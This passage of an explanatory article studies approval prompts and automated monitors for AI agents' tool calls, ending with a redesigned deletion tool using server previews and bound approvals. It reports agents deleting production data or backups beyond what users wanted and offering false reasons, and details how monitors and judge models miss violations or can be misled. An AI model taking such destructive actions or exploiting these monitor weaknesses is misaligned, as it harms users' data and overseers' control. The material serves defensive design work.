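The fourth interface, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's rule. It lists the tool, file and recipient using a record of what the agent did, not the agent's description. A statement of the consequence appears directly above the decision buttons. In the invoice example, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that sending the file would transfer it to the auditor. The interface doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the rule. The reviewer can also open the recorded events behind the statement.

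Most of the improvement across the four groups came from giving people more information. The statement itself was associated with 10 fewer unsafe approvals out of 120. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. This interval includes zero, as do those for comprehension and harmless approvals. The interval for time saved, about five seconds per decision, just excludes zero.

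The statement made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. The third and fourth groups each approved 7 of 30 such requests. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too condensed to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and that reviewers may need a diagram or a step-by-step account.

The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, so they describe the results as exploratory. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than a reviewer would see at work. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe and reviewers kept the fourth group's error rates, they would refuse about 18 harmless requests for every unsafe one they stopped. Few workplaces would tolerate that for long, and reviewers would probably start approving more requests.

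The consequence statements in the study were always correct, but in practice software would have to work them out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which inputs went into each file and counts all of them as its sources, even if the agent copied only part of one. In a separate test with no human reviewers, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and lacked the evidence to decide on six. It also raised five false alerts on 120 harmless actions. Without the links between files and their sources, the share of multi-step violations it detected fell from 86.2% to 60.0%.

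The monitor can also block actions by itself. With two small models as agents, blocking cut the runs in which an agent carried out an unsafe action from 110 of 240 to 13. The agents completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks, down from 214 without blocking. The researchers therefore suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and asking people about the cases it can't decide.

People can't always decide such cases either. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators judged whether a user had authorised each of 106 changes that an agent proposed in simulated office work. They could answer yes, no or unsure, and chose "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. A majority chose yes or no on 78 of the changes, and matched the benchmark's answer on 72 of those. The other 28 changes had no majority for either answer. Three annotators are very few, but the result is a reason to doubt approval prompts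 that offer only "allow" and "refuse", since a person who is unsure has to pick one.

### Approval by habit

The volunteers in that study knew their job was to review requests. Most people who see an approval prompt are busy with something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

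Nothing was hidden in this case, so the testers missed the dangerous commands through inattention. They refused about 17% of them early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

This result calls for caution because Anthropic was comparing manual approval with its own automated product, which did much better. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest description, and the large gap between the two results suggests that the surrounding task greatly affects how many unsafe requests people refuse.

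In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone says little about whether people would catch a harmful one. Users don't accept everything out of habit, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and describe the work at a level users care about. But users also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they detect danger.

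Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines the harm such habits can lead to. It draws on 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which agents damaged or leaked files, or could have. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, then reviewed its labels and refined the definitions.

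User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action, so six reports must belong to both groups. One uninformative prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, a routine install command that runs whatever code the file contains. Another showed a long script that Codex had written to replace one word in a file.

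These counts can't show how often prompts fail, because people post about disasters and leave out the harmful calls they refused, and because only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. The rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses not yet exploited. A report in which the user had turned approvals off also can't show whether a prompt would have helped. But the sample does show that both faults occur in ordinary use. Zhong and colleagues argue that the faults are connected, because people who get many prompts they can't interpret learn to allow everything. Automatic approval was the more common fault, and a more informative prompt can't help someone who has turned prompts off.

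### Faster checking and false confidence

A better display can also make people more confident in a wrong decision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check the work of a web-browsing agent. Participants judged finished answers instead of approving actions beforehand, but they faced a similar problem of working out from a record what the agent had done.

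In the final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company each judged four answers with an existing interface and four with a new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The existing interface listed the agent's steps and screenshots. The new one also listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the relevant steps. It put a green tick next to each requirement the agent had met.

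When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two answers out of 48. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. The sample is small and the interval for this effect only just excludes zero, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

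The ticks are a likely cause. The researchers prepared them by hand but followed the agent's own reasoning, so participants saw a tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly treated as met. One participant accepted an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. In an earlier study in the same paper, a participant ordering pizza and side dishes read in the agent's log that three items had gone into the basket and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

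In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy better with the consequence statement than with the log. Their statements came from recorded events and were always true, whereas some of the ticks were false. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing people with deliberately wrong summaries next, and the tick experiment gives some idea of what that study might find. A server's confirmation message or a contract's readable description could mislead an approver in the same way.

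Linking claims to evidence may reduce this risk. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that links a web agent's answer to the evidence for it. When the agent was wrong, reviewers gave the right answer in 67.9% of trials with the tool and 60.7% without it. When the agent was right, the figures were 96.4% and 89.3%. The linked evidence didn't seem to make reviewers more likely to accept wrong answers, but even with it they missed the right answer in about a third of the trials where the agent was wrong.

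Some reviewers miss defects despite careful work because they check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work contained defects that produced no visible error. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. Similarly, Atlassian's engineers successfully tested their script on 30 sites, but they used a different list of identifiers, so the test could not have revealed the mistake.

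### Models in place of people

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used a classifier model to review actions instead of asking the user. In Anthropic's experiment, this classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that people had approved, while people blocked six that it allowed. Its performance did not decline over a long session.

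Those commands were recognisably dangerous, however. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites earlier tests of the same product that had much worse results. Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had done more than the user wanted. In an outside test, the miss rate was as high as 81%, and 36.8% of the actions were of kinds the classifier doesn't check.

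*Shall We Approve?* tested approvers on harmful commands whose text gives no sign of the harm. In each of its 102 tasks, a user asks an agent to run one of a project's own tools, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, where only the tool's code differed, so blocking the twin was a mistake.

This is the first section's problem turned into an experiment, and the results fit the argument there. TS-Guard, an existing model for reviewing agents' actions, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and also blocked 8.8% of the harmless twins. The researchers then varied what their own approver received:

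| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence, the approver could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. Predicted effects made it safer but no better at recognising harmless commands, because the predictions were still guesses. To observe effects, the system ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reported what changed. In one task, a database migration also dropped three tables. The approver blocked it because the report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

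The researchers made the same comparison inside Claude Code. With the product's built-in classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing it with an approver that received the report of effects lowered this to 6.9%, with the same agent and reviewing model. The approver needed a capable model. A weaker one blocked far fewer harmless twins once it had the report, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

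The method applies to shell commands whose effects stay on one machine. The trial run has no network access because the system can't reverse changes to outside services. A trial run therefore could not have tested the deletion at Railway. To see the effects of that deletion in advance, an approver would need a preview from the server.

An approver with an accurate list of effects must still judge whether they are harmful. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code a summary of the file changes after each command and the ability to undo them. It reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, but accepted the changes in the other three even though the summary showed them. In one of those three, an installer had overwritten the project's settings with production defaults, which Claude treated as normal for an installation. The user could have known that those settings mattered.

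### What a judge of arguments relies on

In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges, which are models that review structured tool calls one argument at a time. A judge reads the conversation and the tool's schema, then scores how likely a proposed value is to be correct. They tested seven judges on three collections of tool calls with known right answers. For each judge, they set the passing score so that the judge accepted 80% of correct values, then examined which correct values it rejected.

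Judges were much less likely to accept correct identifiers when they couldn't see where the identifiers came from. In one case, an agent searched for a rental car at Perth Airport and then used a correct vehicle identifier from the results. The identifier appeared 2,946 characters into the search result, but the judges received only the first 1,000. All four judges shown in the example rejected it. On that collection, the acceptance rate was 56 to 81 percentage points lower for correct values missing from the shortened conversation than for values the judges could see. Deployed agents commonly shorten old tool results this way to save space.

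Correct defaults had a similar problem even when the judges received everything. If a value matched the schema's default and the user hadn't mentioned it, judges accepted it 14 to 51 percentage points less often than a value from the conversation. The schema already showed them the default, and repeating it on a separate line changed acceptance by at most about six points. A sentence that gave the expected value and explained why the default applied had a much larger effect, raising acceptance to between 73% and 88% in the cases tested.

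One remedy for UniSuper's problem is to require callers to write out consequential settings. This makes the effective values visible, but it also adds values to the call that the user never mentioned, which these judges tend to reject. If the caller leaves a setting out, a judge that scores one supplied value at a time can't assess that setting.

Ma and colleagues then tested whether the judges were merely cautious about missing information. They put eight possible values in an earlier tool result, with the right one either in view or beyond the cut, and kept a wrong one in view throughout. On a scale where 100 means the judge always scores right values above wrong ones and 50 is guessing, the judges scored between 92 and nearly 100 when they could see the right value, and between 40 and 49 when they couldn't. Cautious judges would have doubted every value, but these preferred the wrong one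 they could see. When three of the judges were given the full history, their scores recovered almost completely.

The researchers address this by having a separate model read the full history and write down the expected value and its source, without seeing the value the agent proposed. Giving the judge this reference along with the call improved the results of every judge they tried. The separation matters for the same reason as in the earlier design where the caller states the type it expects. When the separate model could see the proposed value, it gave a wrong expected value up to six times as often.

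The judges followed the reference even when it was wrong. The researchers took references that named the right value and changed only that value to a wrong one. On the two collections whose errors came from real models, acceptance of right values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. Many verdicts that had been correct without a reference became incorrect. The effect on wrong values was weaker on the third collection, where the researchers had generated the errors by rule.

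Ma and colleagues used specialised scoring models and open models of up to 27 billion parameters as judges, and leave frontier models to later work. Stronger models may depend less on the text they are given. But no model can tell from a UUID alone what it refers to, so it needs text that links the two. At Atlassian, that text would have been the handover between the teams, which contained the site identifiers but described them as apps. A judge that compared the script with the handover would have found every identifier in it and very probably accepted all 883.

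An organisation that lets a model approve calls therefore needs to control where the model gets the information it checks them against. For a deletion, the server's record of what the identifier refers to is a better source than the agent's conversation, which may contain the same mistake as the call. Ma and colleagues recommend sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't depend on the judge, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A person who sees only the identifier and the same conversation will have no better evidence than the model had.

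## What a tool definition must expose: one deletion tool rewritten

An invented hosting service lets agents delete a storage volume with this tool:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "description": "Delete a storage volume.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "volume_id": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["volume_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
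  }
}
```

An agent that is cleaning up a staging environment calls the tool, and the client asks a person for approval:

```text
Allow delete_volume?
volume_id: 7f3c9a52-1e08-4b6d-9c47-d20b8e6fa135
Agent's reason: Removing an unused staging volume.
```

The agent has picked the wrong volume. It holds a company's live orders, and deleting it also destroys the backups. The request that deleted PocketOS's database had the same form. The only informative line in the prompt is the reason the agent gives, which is false.

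A better prompt needs facts from several places:

| What the approver needs | Tool definition | Server, at call time | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | what kind of object the tool acts on | name, type, owner, environment, last use | displays the name beside the identifier |
| Effective values | which settings exist | the values it will use | marks the ones the agent chose |
| Everything else affected | the general rule | the list and the counts | displays the counts, opens the list on request |
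| Undo | the usual period | the deadline and the exceptions | converts the time zone |
| What nobody checked | checks the server never makes | checks that failed this time | displays "unknown", not zero |
| The purpose | nothing | nothing | displays the agent's reason, marked as unchecked |

Only the server can look up what a specific call would affect, and only after the agent has chosen the arguments. The rewritten service therefore has a second tool, `preview_delete_volume`, which takes the same arguments and changes nothing, much like a Terraform plan. The client runs the preview and builds the confirmation prompt directly from the reply, because an agent summarising the reply could leave out important details.

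### A name to read and an identifier to send

The preview first adds the target:

```text
Delete the volume "orders-db"?
Environment: production
Owner: Payments team
Last written to: 2 minutes ago
Identifier: 7f3c9a52-1e08-4b6d-9c47-d20b8e6fa135
```

The agent could also have supplied a name, but it would have based that name on the same mistaken belief that led it to this volume. The approver would then have seen "old staging volume" next to a production volume's identifier, with no way to notice the mismatch.

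Designers get conflicting advice about identifiers. The Model Context Protocol recommends opaque ones. Google's *Resource names*, part of the company's API design rules, prefers readable paths such as `publishers/123/books/les-miserables` and advises against letting users choose a UUID as an ID.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives a different reason to avoid UUIDs, which is that they make the model less accurate. Replacing them in a tool's responses with meaningful names, or even numbers counted from zero, made Claude significantly more precise in retrieval tasks because it invented fewer details. Anthropic gives no figure for the improvement. Because agents sometimes need the identifier for a later call, it suggests letting them choose between a concise and a detailed response. In its Slack example, the concise response uses 72 tokens instead of 206 but omits the identifier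 needed to fetch a thread's replies.

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, go further and let the agent send a description, such as "downtown branch", which the server matches to a record. They tested one mid-range model on 50 tasks with ordinary tools and with redesigned ones. Errors from invented identifiers fell from 14 to 2, and completed tasks rose from 32 to 44. The redesigned tools also returned more helpful error messages and suggested next steps, so the improvement can't be attributed to the descriptions alone.

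Deleting something identified only by a description is risky. In one of Pan and Hou's examples, "downtown branch" matches two stores, with scores of 0.85 and 0.72. If one score is high enough, the server chooses without asking. In a small check of 20 tasks, tools that reported a confidence above 0.8 succeeded 91% of the time, which is too low for deleting a database. The best match can also change between approval and execution if a new branch opens.

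Using descriptions for search and identifiers for deletion mostly removes the conflict. The agent can search by description and receive names and identifiers. The deletion call then contains the identifier, and the prompt displays the name that the server looked up from it. When a call needs approval, Pan and Hou's system similarly saves the matched records and later runs the saved request.

The displayed name can still mislead. According to Google's *Standard fields*, users can change a display name, and two resources may share one. If there is another "orders-db" in staging, the prompt should mention it. Somebody may also have named a live volume "old-test" or "staging copy, safe to delete". The client should put the name in quotation marks, limit its length (Google recommends at most 63 characters), and take the environment from the server's records.

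Those records can also be out of date, but the time of the last write is harder to get wrong. An approver who reads "2 minutes ago" has good reason to doubt that the volume is unused, whatever its name and label suggest.

### Values the caller left out

The original tool accepts only an identifier, but the server behind it has two settings, which the preview now displays:

```text
Grace period: 2 days (server default)
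Delete backups: yes (server default)
```

The agent's reason can't cover these settings, because the agent had no way to choose them and may never have learned that they exist.

For values of this kind, MongoDB's API standards require one field for what the user set and a separate read-only field for what the service uses. In MongoDB's example, `clusterTier` is "M10" while `effectiveClusterTier` is "M30", so anyone who sees both fields can tell that the service isn't running what the user asked for. *Server-Modified Values and Defaults*, one of the design rules Google publishes on aip.dev, similarly forbids a server from changing a field that belongs to the client, even one the client left empty.

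Both rules concern resources that still exist after the call, so a user can read the effective value then. A deletion may leave nothing to read, so the preview has to return the values before the deletion runs.

MongoDB also recommends that true-or-false settings default to false, because a lot of software can't distinguish false from a missing field. The rewritten tool follows this advice by adding a `delete_backups` argument that defaults to false, so a caller who forgets the field doesn't delete the backups.

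### Everything else the deletion would reach

Google's *Standard methods* makes a cascading delete visible in the call. The server must refuse to delete a publisher that still has books unless the request sets a field called `force` to true. This protects a caller who forgot about the books, but it helps an approver less, because `"force": true` looks the same whether the publisher has one book or ten thousand.

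Google's *Criteria-based delete* sets a more informative rule for bulk deletion. A "purge" request deletes everything that matches a filter, but only if the caller sets `force`. Otherwise, the server just returns a count and a sample of the matching names. The sample should be large enough "to catch clearly obvious mistakes", and Google suggests 100 names. Google Cloud's *Class PurgeDocumentsResponse (0.13.12)* documents a service that returns up to 100 names chosen at random.

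How much a random sample helps depends on how common the mistake is. If a share *s* of the matching resources is wrong, a sample of *n* names contains at least one of them with a probability of about

**1 − (1 − s)ⁿ**

A random sample of 100 names has a 99.4% chance of including at least one wrong resource if one in twenty is wrong, but only a 9.5% chance if one in a thousand is. The approver must also recognise the wrong name to catch the mistake.

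Leaving `force` out of a purge request produces a harmless preview, but leaving it out of an ordinary deletion request still deletes any resource that has no children. An agent that knew only the purge rule could delete a resource while trying to preview the deletion. The rewritten service avoids this with a separate preview tool and a field named `delete_backups`.

Some services haven't supported the preview. Rust Digger's *purge config.proto* is a stored copy of a Google API definition for deleting records of users' activity. According to a comment in it, `force` is not yet supported and purge requests delete permanently. In that version, a caller who omitted `force` to get a count would apparently have deleted the records.

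Deletion can also change things that it leaves in place. Kong's *DELETE Endpoints*, from a company that makes software for managing APIs, warns that deleting a shared resource can remove its links to others and alter how they behave. The preview for the volume therefore lists both kinds of effect:

```text
Also destroyed: 6 backups, the newest from 03:00 today
Also affected: 2 services lose their storage (checkout, invoices)
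```

The server can count everything at the time of the request, whereas any list of backups the agent made earlier in its session could be hours old and would omit anything the agent's credentials didn't let it see. The server should also report resources the approver isn't allowed to inspect, even if it gives only their number.

### The deadline for undoing it

A grace period of two days is a setting. An approver needs a date, and needs to know what the undo would not bring back:

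```text
Undo: the volume, until Sunday 6 December, 14:05 UTC (if deleted now)
No undo: the 6 backups
```

The weekday is useful because someone approving the call on a Friday can see that the period will end before Monday. The second line reveals a fault in the service. It would be better to delay deleting the backups too, as Railway now does.

Google's *Soft delete* recommends that a soft-deleted resource have a `purge_time`, and Google forbids the service to destroy the resource before then. It also recommends that a soft deletion return the resource itself instead of an empty reply. Returning the resource would have kept Railway's users from repeatedly trying to delete the same volume.

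An agent may believe a deletion is reversible because of last year's documentation or a dashboard with different rules, so the deadline for undoing it has to come from the server that will enforce that deadline.

In April 2026 Google added a rule that "expunge", an operation that destroys a resource immediately, must have a separate permission from delete. An organisation can let an agent delete volumes without letting it expunge them, so if someone approves a deletion by mistake, there is time to recover the volume. The rewritten tool follows this rule by requiring a grace period of at least one day.

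### What the server did not check

The hosting service can find its own volumes, backups and attached services. It can't find an accounting program elsewhere that copies the orders every night, or tell whether the company has a legal duty to keep them. The prompt needs a line for this:

```text
Not checked: programs and copies outside this service
```

Without that line, an approver might take "2 services" for a complete list. The agent can't supply the missing information because it doesn't know which checks the server made. The tool definition can list the checks the server never makes, and the preview adds any that failed this time. If the backup system doesn't respond, the prompt should read "Backups: could not check", since "0 backups" would be false.

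The line should stay short. If it listed every possible dependency, it would be the same on every prompt and people would soon stop reading it.

### The tool after the rewrite

The deletion tool now has this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "description": "Delete a storage volume. Its owner can restore it during the grace period. Backups have no grace period. The server does not check for programs or copies outside this service.",
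  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "volume_id": { "type": "string" },
      "grace_days": {
        "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 30, "default": 2
      },
      "delete_backups": {
        "type": "boolean",
        "default": false,
        "description": "If false, the server refuses to delete a volume that has backups."
      },
      "preview_id": { "type": "string" }
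    },
    "required": ["volume_id", "preview_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The preview tool promises the facts in its output schema:

```json
{
  "name": "preview_delete_volume",
  "description": "Report what delete_volume would do with these settings. Changes nothing.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
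    "properties": {
      "volume_id": { "type": "string" },
      "grace_days": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 30 },
      "delete_backups": { "type": "boolean" }
    },
    "required": ["volume_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "target": { "type": "object" },
      "effective_values": { "type": "object" },
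      "also_affected": { "type": "array" },
      "undo": { "type": "object" },
      "not_checked": { "type": "array" },
      "preview_id": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["target", "effective_values", "also_affected",
                 "undo", "not_checked", "preview_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

A full version would also list the fields inside `target` and the others. From the reply, the client builds this prompt:

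```text
Delete the PRODUCTION volume "orders-db" and its 6 backups?

Owner:          Payments team
Last written:   2 minutes ago
Also affected:  2 services lose their storage (checkout, invoices)
Undo:           volume until Sunday 6 December, 14:05 UTC
                backups: none
Grace period:   2 days (server default)
Delete backups: yes (set by the agent)
Not checked:    programs and copies outside this service
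Identifier:     7f3c9a52-1e08-4b6d-9c47-d20b8e6fa135
                (another "orders-db" exists in staging)

Agent's reason, not checked: Removing an unused staging volume.
```

An approver who reads only the heading will probably refuse. The client assembles the heading from separate fields, so a careless server developer can't reduce it to "Are you sure?" The agent's reason comes last, so the approver can compare it with the facts.

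The Model Context Protocol doesn't require a client to run one tool before another, so this design needs a client written for it. If the client doesn't support the preview, the server could use elicitation to send the user the same text as a question, though few clients relay such questions by default.

### Checking the agent's reason

The server can't tell why anyone wants the volume deleted, so the agent's reason is still useful. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (July 2026), Zhu and Wang propose treating that reason as a set of claims to verify. The agent fills in fixed fields for the purpose, the target, the expected effect and the risk. A program outside the agent compares these fields with the server's records, including the user's original request and the current policy.

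If a claim contradicts an important record, the program refuses the call. If a record is missing, it sends the call to a person, because it never counts an unknown fact as a match. It then combines its decision with the ordinary permission checks and applies the strictest result, so a persuasive explanation can't give an agent access it lacked. For quantities, it requires

**amount in the call ≤ amount the agent claims ≤ amount the user's request allows**

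An agent that says it will export 100 records but requests 5,000 fails the first comparison. For the volume, the check would compare the agent's claim of "staging" with the server's record of "production" and refuse the call before anyone saw a prompt.

Zhu and Wang tested versions of the check on 96 written scenarios that contained a serious contradiction. When the check accepted any free-text reason, 60 calls got through. Requiring correctly formatted fields lowered this only to 55, which fits the first section's point about validation. When the check compared the claims with the call's own contents, 35 got through, and when it compared them with all the server's records, none did.

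The researchers wrote both the scenarios and the rules that determined the right answers, so the zero confirms that the program follows its rules but doesn't measure how many real mistakes the program would catch. No people took part, and none of the actions ran.

Four models were also asked to fill in the fields. The resulting decision was correct in 71 of the 88 first attempts that got a response, and in 66 of 84 after the models received feedback. Letting an agent revise its claims until they pass therefore seems to help little, and detailed feedback could teach an attacker how to get past the check.

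Zhu and Wang warn that a "verified" label may make people more confident even when the server's record is wrong. The false green ticks in the web-browsing agent experiment had a similar effect. A label such as "from the server's records" is safer because it names the source without implying that the record is correct.

### An approval that any change cancels

European payment law already requires part of this design. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, when a payment provider must verify the identity of someone paying electronically, it must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates the code.

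The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering at every stage. Bybit's signers lacked that protection.

The EU is revising its payments law, but the new rules are not yet in force. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October and that the European Parliament still has to vote.

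In the rewritten tool, `preview_id` does the job of the payment code. The server computes it from what the approver saw:

**preview_id = keyed hash(identifier, name, environment, owner, effective values, affected resources)**

Only the server has the key, so an agent can't forge the result. When the deletion request arrives, the server recomputes the result and refuses the request if the two differ. If a seventh backup has appeared since the preview, the client must run a new preview and ask for approval again. The `preview_id` proves only that somebody ran the preview, so the client must still hold the call until the approver answers.

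Google's deletion rules contain a simpler version. A request can include an "etag", a short tag that the server calculates from the resource, and the server must abort the deletion if the tag no longer matches the resource's current one.

Designers have to decide which changes cancel an approval. The orders volume changes every few seconds, so if every write cancelled approval, the preview would be out of date before anyone could approve it. Under the European rule, only a change to the amount or the payee cancels an approval. The `preview_id` covers more, but it leaves out the data stored on the volume and the time of the last write.

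### Why other tools have no "amount and payee"

Two facts can summarise a payment because every payment moves money to someone. Deletions have no comparable unit, since six backups may be worthless copies or the only record of a year's orders. A tool that runs SQL queries is even harder to summarise, because one query may read a single row and the next may empty a table. Each tool's designers have to work out which facts matter, and for some tools that depends on the arguments.

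The payment summary also becomes harder to use when there are many payees. The European Banking Authority was asked whether a company paying a large batch must be made aware of every recipient. It answered, in *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, that the payer should be able to check the list if they wish, and that the code must be tied to every payee on it.

This is a good model for cascades. The prompt for the volume shows "6 backups" and lets the approver open the list, and the approval covers all six whether or not they do. An approver who doesn't open it can still approve something they would have refused, but nobody can replace an item on the list afterwards.

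### What the fuller prompt costs

The preview takes time and computing. In Pan and Hou's comparison, the redesigned tools raised the average time from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds and the number of tokens from 1,840 to 2,520. Elsewhere, Pan and Hou describe this 680-token increase as a saving per task, which contradicts these figures. An extra 1.5 seconds hardly matters before a permanent deletion but would be a nuisance before every search. Only 25 of their 85 tools include a preview.

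Deciding which calls need approval is harder. Pan and Hou's system raises a call's risk level if the action is irreversible or affects more than ten items. It lowers the level if the call affects a single item, and again if everything is in the caller's own store. Under these rules, a call that permanently deletes one live database could fall from high risk to medium and run without approval, unless the tool's designer had marked it as always requiring approval. The count of affected items should include everything that depends on the item being deleted.

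Previews can also leak private information. The reply contains names of systems, teams and possibly customers, and if it enters the model's conversation, a hidden instruction could make the agent send it elsewhere. To prevent this, the client can show the full reply to the approver and tell the agent only whether the call was approved. The server should also check permissions before confirming that a resource exists, as Google requires for deletions. Otherwise, an attacker could use previews to discover what a company has stored. Zhu and Wang protect privacy in their records by storing hashes instead of the original text. This works for a log, but an approver who saw only a hash could not tell what the call would delete.

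More text also gives people more to skip. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests even when the consequence was clearly stated. The client can leave out lines that report nothing unusual, such as the absence of duplicate names. It should always show the undo line, because an approver who doesn't see one may assume that recovery is possible.

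The rewritten definition does not stop a dishonest server from returning a harmless preview and then destroying something else. Organisations can only avoid such servers or limit their access. An honest server's preview can also be wrong if developers change the deletion code and forget to update the preview, so the deletion should use the list that the preview produced. Developers can also test the tool regularly by deleting disposable volumes and comparing the results with the previews.

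No server can report every consequence of a deletion. PocketOS's host could not have predicted that people would arrive to collect cars that had no booking, but someone who knew the business and saw the words "production" and "reservations" could have. This is a strong reason to put the name and environment first.

### When time to undo is better than a fuller prompt

A fuller prompt makes mistaken approvals rarer, and an undo period makes each one less costly. If *p* is the chance that somebody notices the mistake in time, then

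**expected loss from a mistaken approval = p × cost of the interruption + (1 − p) × cost of permanent loss**

For a live database, *p* is close to 1 because customers complain within minutes. A two-day undo period will then probably prevent more harm than any improvement to the approval prompt. It also protects people who have turned prompts off, and covers scripts that run at night when nobody is there to approve the deletion. It is the better choice when the approver doesn't own the data and can't judge its value.

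If people open an archive only once a year, a 30-day grace period will probably end before anyone notices the archive is gone. A prompt that reads "tax records, last opened 11 months ago" or a much longer grace period would be more useful.

The server can raise *p* by cutting off access as soon as the grace period begins. This interrupts people who depend on the volume, but alerts them while it still exists. Keeping the volume running until the deadline would avoid that interruption, but the only warning might be an email that the owner overlooked.

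Undo periods don't work for actions whose effects leave the system, such as sending an email or publishing a file, because nobody can take back what someone has already read. The server could hold a message for ten minutes before sending it, but that helps only if someone looks at it again in that time. For such actions, most of the protection has to come from a prompt that identifies the recipient and what they will receive.
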